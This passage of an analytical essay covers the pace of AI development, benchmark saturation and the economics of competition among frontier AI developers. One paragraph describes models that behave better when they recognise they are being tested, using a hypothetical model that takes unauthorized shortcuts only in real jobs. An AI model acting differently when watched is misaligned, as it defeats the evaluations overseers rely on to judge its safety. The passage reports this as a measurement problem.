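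The tools have improved a lot since then, but the experiment has become hard to repeat. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many programmers now refuse to take part because they might have to work without AI. Those who refuse probably benefit the most from AI, so the results understate its effect. Some participants also run several agents at once, so it is hard to tell how long any one task took.

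Even a company with full access to its own data can be unsure how much AI is speeding up its research. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

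In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI development, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, was saying that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The situation at Google may have changed quickly, or the October report may have used a stricter standard than an executive would in an interview.

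Forecasts depend heavily on whether the faster pace of progress continues. If Anthropic keeps moving at twice its old pace, it will make four years' worth of progress in the next two. It will make six years' worth if the pace doubles again in the second year, but only three if the pace returns to normal after the first. Cotra points out that extending the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That forecast and Lifland's, which has AI research fully automated in 2027, would both fail if research is limited less by labor than by experiments, which can take weeks no matter who designs them.

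Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their compute. If several companies published these figures every few months, forecasters could see a change in the pace of AI development before it appeared in products.

### When the tests stop working

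Tests become less useful for measuring progress as models approach the highest possible score. Understanding AI follows the scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2 percent two years later. Scores leveled off because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent. A forecaster who looked only at MMLU would have wrongly concluded that AI had almost stopped improving, just before models learned to reason.

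Developers and researchers then write harder tests, and a capability index puts the old and new ones on a single scale, which works as long as enough models take both. But nobody can forecast scores on a test that doesn't exist yet. If a test were hard enough for the models of 2028, today's models would all score close to zero on it, so we would learn little about them.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Suppose a model takes an unauthorized shortcut in 1 percent of real jobs but never when it notices it is being tested. If it notices 90 percent of the time, 1,000 tests will show about one shortcut instead of ten. Among four recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 had the best score in an automated check for bad behavior but was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, according to 机器之心. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. It is therefore harder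 to predict how safely the next model will behave than how well it will solve problems.

A measure can also become misleading once a company has a reason to manipulate it. Kaplan worries that this could happen to loss if governments or companies use it to limit development. A developer could change the last part of pretraining so that the loss looked worse, then make up the difference with reinforcement learning. Customers wouldn't notice, because they don't pay for a low loss. Making a model look worse on a broad capability index would be harder, since the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

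Even an honestly compiled index can miss the change that matters most for the next forecast. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an internal model that led Anthropic's best released model by only 1.5 points on the AECI, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, the internal model did far better than Mythos Preview, which had scored 54.8 percent. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic hadn't bothered to give the model the general skills the index measures, because the company built it for internal use.

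## Whether the market will end with a few developers or many

Forecasts of how many companies will build frontier models go out of date quickly. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) recall that their first draft, from September 2023, described OpenAI as the clear leader, with GPT-4 well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' votes. Korinek and Vipra still saw strong reasons to think the market could shrink to a few companies, or even one.

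### Forces that favor a few large developers

A foundation model costs the same to train whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. If a developer spreads a $2 billion training cost over 100 trillion tokens, each million tokens has to bring in $20 to cover it. A developer with four times the sales needs only $5, so it can charge $15 less and still break even. Economists call this an economy of scale. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can explain a tax form and fix a program. A rival that served only accountants would have to pay for most of the same training.

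The number of developers a market can support depends on whether costs or sales grow faster. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled each year, a trend that could lead to a model costing a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If sales grew more slowly, the market would support fewer developers each year.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales have grown very fast so far. OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Anthropic's must have been about $4.7 billion, judging by the later figures and growth rates in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. In the third quarter, the two companies together took in about $27 billion, 2.6 times their first-quarter total.

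Final training runs have not become as expensive as the old trend implied. At the rental price in the earlier example, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have cost less than $119 million to train. But a developer also has to pay for experiments and for computers to serve its customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute. No start-up could sign contracts on that scale.

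Data is a weaker advantage than it first seems. Developers learn from their users, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider this the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that a company that is behind can gain more from extra data than the leader does, if the value of additional data falls quickly enough. A developer's first million corrected answers probably improve its model more than its tenth million. But newcomers have more trouble collecting text. By 2024, 79 percent of American news sites blocked the programs OpenAI used to gather it.

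Owning chips or data centers may matter more. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for graphics processors in 2023, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market, according to figures the OECD cites. A cloud company that also builds models could charge rival developers more or make them wait for capacity. But customers can benefit when one company does both, because they pay one company's profit margin instead of two.

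Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models makes faster progress on the next ones. If a leader is three months ahead and its models let it work 20 percent faster than its closest rival, its lead grows to 5.4 months after a year. If AI instead speeds up both companies equally, the lead gets shorter, because at double speed the rival needs only six weeks to make what used to be three months of progress. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is increasing its lead over rivals.

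Anthropic does expect the loop to be decisive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares, concludes that the company's core plan is to have AI improve its own successors. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company selling shares has reason to describe a grand plan, but it also has to warn investors about what could ruin it.

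### Forces that keep the market open

The leading models have been similar enough for customers to replace one with another. The ranking that Korinek and Vipra use works like the rating system in chess. If model A's score is d points higher than model B's, then:

chance that users prefer A's answer = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In November 2024, OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, so users preferred its answer about 55 percent of the time. They preferred it to the answer from Anthropic's fourth-place model about 58 percent of the time. Few people will pay twice as much for a model whose answers they prefer only 55 percent of the time.

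When products are this similar, each seller can win customers by charging a little less, so prices fall until they barely cover the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to it in 2024. Imitation and open weights also push prices down. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, and any company with suitable servers can sell access to them. Many business customers can also switch models easily.

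Under this pressure, the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly by half each year. Over the same 27 months, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47.

The OECD also reports that the number of developers on the "AI economic frontier" rose from two to eight over three years. This frontier consists of the best model at every price. Suppose model A scores 60 and costs $5 per million tokens, B scores 50 and costs $1, and C scores 45 and costs $2. A and B are on the frontier, but C isn't, because B is better and cheaper. A developer can therefore reach the frontier with a modest model at a very low price, so having eight developers there doesn't mean that eight can build something close to the strongest model.

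The count also doesn't show how customers are divided among the developers. There could be eight developers on the frontier whether two companies made 80 percent of sales or all eight had equal shares. The OECD says that data on market shares is hard to obtain.

### Why the OECD expects the risks to grow

Despite these figures, the OECD expects the risks to competition to increase. It points out that search engines and social media became concentrated after a few companies gained control of important inputs or of access to users. In AI, the largest companies can still outspend everybody else. The five largest American technology companies spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

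Higher energy prices and interest rates hurt small developers more, because large companies that own their data centers can absorb the cost more easily. Safety concerns could also favor large companies. A bank that worries about what an agent might do in its systems may prefer to buy the agent, the cloud service and the security software from one company. Replacing the agent would then mean replacing the other two.

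Korinek and Vipra's history of digital platforms is a reason not to be too reassured by low prices. Many of those markets also began with rapid entry and years of losses. When the losses became too large, most of the companies disappeared and the survivors could charge much more. AI differs in some ways. For example, one ChatGPT user gains little directly when another joins. But one would expect falling prices and large losses both in a market that stays competitive and in the years before most companies in a market fail.

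### How long a lead has to last

A developer can recover its training costs only if it earns enough before customers move to something better. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $5 per million tokens above the cost of running it. Its developer then has to sell 400 trillion tokens:

$2,000,000,000 ÷ $5 × 1,000,000 tokens = 400 trillion tokens

The table shows what this requires if all customers leave when a rival overtakes the model. It assumes that each user needs 10 million tokens a month, which is plausible for someone who works with agents all day, and that the whole market buys 200 trillion.

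| Length of the lead | Tokens to sell each month | Users needed | Developers the market can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 133 trillion | 13.3 million | 1 |
| 6 months | 67 trillion | 6.7 million | 3 |
| 12 months | 33 trillion | 3.3 million | 6 |
| 24 months | 17 trillion | 1.7 million | 12 |

Short leads are good for customers, who soon get something better or cheaper. In this example, though, they also leave room for fewer developers, because each has less time to earn back its costs. So the rapid changes of leader that make the market look open today could help leave it with only a few developers.

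In practice, customers leave at different times, but those who stay may pay less. Suppose the developer sells 30 trillion tokens a month and earns $900 million during a six-month lead. If a rival then forces it to cut its margin from $5 to $1 per million tokens, it needs another 37 months to earn the remaining $1.1 billion, and hardly anyone will want the model by then.

Followers can recover their costs more easily if they can copy part of the work. One that spends $200 million has to sell only 40 trillion tokens at the same margin. Over three months that is about 13 trillion a month, so the market in the table could support 15 such companies. The result then depends on whether anyone still pays the $2 billion for the model that the followers copy.

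A developer can also protect its margin by being better at a particular job. A law firm may keep paying extra for the model that reads contracts best, even after another model has overtaken it at programming. Three or four developers with different strengths could therefore all recover their costs in a market that would support only one if their models were identical.

### Whether the money will last

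OpenAI hasn't reached that point yet. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose almost 50 percent from the previous quarter, to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina. The company spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that price cuts helped bring in new customers, and that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any share listing until 2027.

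Anthropic is much closer to breaking even than OpenAI. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term compute. This comparison somewhat exaggerates Anthropic's lead, because the two companies count sales through partners differently. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $20, Anthropic counts $100 as revenue, while on some partner sales OpenAI would count only $80.

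Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion, but this figure is a poor measure of its business. Mowshowitz explains that almost all of the loss came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares, and as the shares became more valuable, it had to record the increase as a loss. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

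Investors were still eager to buy in November. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17 percent above the offer price, although American share indexes had fallen to their lowest level in seven months, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. One day's gain doesn't show that investors will keep funding the industry's spending plans. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, by Bloomberg's count.

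The Bank of England puts the largest cloud companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. Its figure is higher partly because it includes existing debt and guarantees and adds SpaceX. Neither total represents losses, and much of the money would be paid out over many years. But the companies are borrowing more to fund this spending. The Bank expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

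The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one place has become more likely to spread. Nvidia's stake in OpenAI, which uses Nvidia's chips, is an example of circular financing. If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia could lose sales and see its investment shrink at the same time, and lenders who had financed data centers for OpenAI would be in trouble too.

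### What a funding shortage would do

The leaders could survive for a while without new investors. OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities early in 2026. It used up $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter, and at that rate the money would last about five years. If it lost cash as fast as its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter, the money would run out in under two. (The two measures differ because some costs, such as paying employees in shares, use no cash.)

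Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public, according to Mowshowitz, and selling shares raised another $81.3 billion. The total is a little under a quarter of its compute commitments, so it needs its sales to keep growing. Such commitments are dangerous in a downturn because a company may have to pay for computers it has no use for, though Google and Meta can fall back on advertising revenue.

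Entrants that have to raise money would suffer first. An investor who can back only one company will probably choose one with customers over one that has yet to release a model, such as Safe Superintelligence.

However, an entrant that already had money could benefit. If struggling companies rented out their spare chips and the rental price fell from $3 to $1.50 an hour, the $119 million training run would cost about $60 million. People would still have the open-weight models they had already downloaded, though fewer companies might pay to develop new ones.

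A shortage would probably leave fewer developers at the frontier, but those that remained would be under less pressure. With less money for new models, each model would stay competitive longer. In the earlier example, lengthening the lead from six months to a year halves the number of tokens a developer has to sell each month.

### What competition authorities have done

In January 2024 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A year later its staff reported that such deals could give the cloud companies a share of the developers' revenue, some say in their decisions and access to their confidential information. The deals also required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud service. The staff warned that this could make it harder for a developer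 to change suppliers and for other developers to get computing power, but the report didn't require any changes to the contracts.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has identified similar risks. In March 2025 it decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but didn't control it. It had earlier treated Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff as a merger, but cleared it. Korinek and Vipra mention similar deals between Amazon and Adept and between Google and Character.AI. Such deals can give a large company most of what it wants from a start-up without formally buying it, so authorities that review only ordinary purchases would miss some of the concentration.

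Authorities have also acted against companies that could use an older product to promote their AI. In September 2025 an American judge who had earlier ruled that Google illegally monopolized search barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. The judge also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. That December, the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

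Korinek and Vipra suggest several other remedies. Common standards would make it easier to switch models, and a duty to treat customers equally would stop a developer from favoring its own applications. Both would probably do more good than harm. Forcing companies to share data is harder because it can conflict with privacy law. Forcing them to share research would weaken the intelligence feedback loop but could also spread dangerous knowledge.

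Rapid changes in who leads also make it hard for regulators to decide when to act. The European Union's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses rely on to reach customers. Korinek and Vipra note that a company must meet the criteria for three years before it gets this status. Leads in AI have been much shorter, so the law could end up covering a company that no longer leads. But if regulators act as soon as one company gets ahead, they may restrict a company whose lead would have disappeared anyway.

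### Four possible outcomes

The market could end with one dominant developer, a small group, many interchangeable suppliers, or with governments deciding who may use the strongest models. These outcomes can coexist. Hundreds of companies might sell models that explain tax forms, while three sell the best programming agents and governments restrict models that are good at breaking into computers.

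One company could take most of the market only if its lead grew faster than others could copy its work. The best evidence that this could happen is the speed-up in Anthropic's research and signs that the leading companies have internal models well ahead of anything on sale. A company could use such a model to build the next one without letting competitors learn from its answers.

The market's history, however, suggests that a leading developer can be overtaken. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, together had 69 percent of the market for generative AI, and Google was second with 7 percent. Less than three years later, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Google also says that AI is helping it build better models, so Anthropic may not be the only developer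 speeding up. Dominance would look much more likely if one developer stayed clearly ahead in most kinds of work for 18 months while rivals had about as much compute.

An outcome with a small group of developers requires high fixed costs but no runaway lead. This best fits the market at the end of 2026, because only a few companies can pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, and the leaders keep overtaking each other. The group's members can still change. xAI had the third-ranked model in Korinek and Vipra's 2024 comparison only 17 months after it was founded, though few newcomers have an owner as rich as Elon Musk.

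A small group of developers doesn't guarantee low prices. Companies that compete hard often match each other's prices, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, but so do companies that want to avoid a price war. Profit margins would help distinguish the two. OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, rose from 33 to 39 percent in the first quarter. If several leaders' margins kept rising while weaker rivals left the market, a small group that avoids competing on price would become more likely.

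The market could end with many interchangeable suppliers only if better models stopped mattering much to buyers. A better model may already matter little to a company that uses AI to sort invoices. The growth to 47 developers, the steep fall in prices and the short lag of open-weight models all support an outcome with many suppliers. If customers can download a model that does the job, they will pay only for the computers that run it.

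If every model sells for little more than its running cost, nobody can recover $2 billion from sales, so somebody with another source of income has to pay for progress. Alibaba and Meta have done this, but both have become less willing to give away their best work. Customers also still pay extra for tasks that only the best closed models can do. This outcome would look more likely if large customers moved most of their difficult work to open-weight models, or if a leading developer cut its training budget because customers wouldn't pay more for the next model.

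**If governments decide who gets access**, the number of developers would matter less than who had permission to use their models. This assumes that governments consider the strongest models too dangerous or too valuable for open sale, and that they can enforce their decisions. The best evidence for this outcome is the United States' export controls on chips and the twenty days in June when it kept Anthropic's best models off the market.

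Companies have begun to limit access themselves. The OECD warns that Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos models could give the chosen companies an unfair advantage. A bank with access, for instance, could find and repair weaknesses in its software months before a competitor. Foreign customers might be even less certain of access, because most leading models come from the United States or China, and a decision in either country could cut off hospitals and banks elsewhere.

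However, the restrictions of 2026 were mostly temporary or covered only a few models, and governments can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The United States and China also each have a reason to let their companies sell abroad, because customers would otherwise buy from the other country. But a law requiring a license to buy frontier models, as well as to release them, would make that outcome more likely, especially if China stopped its developers from publishing their best weights at about the same time.
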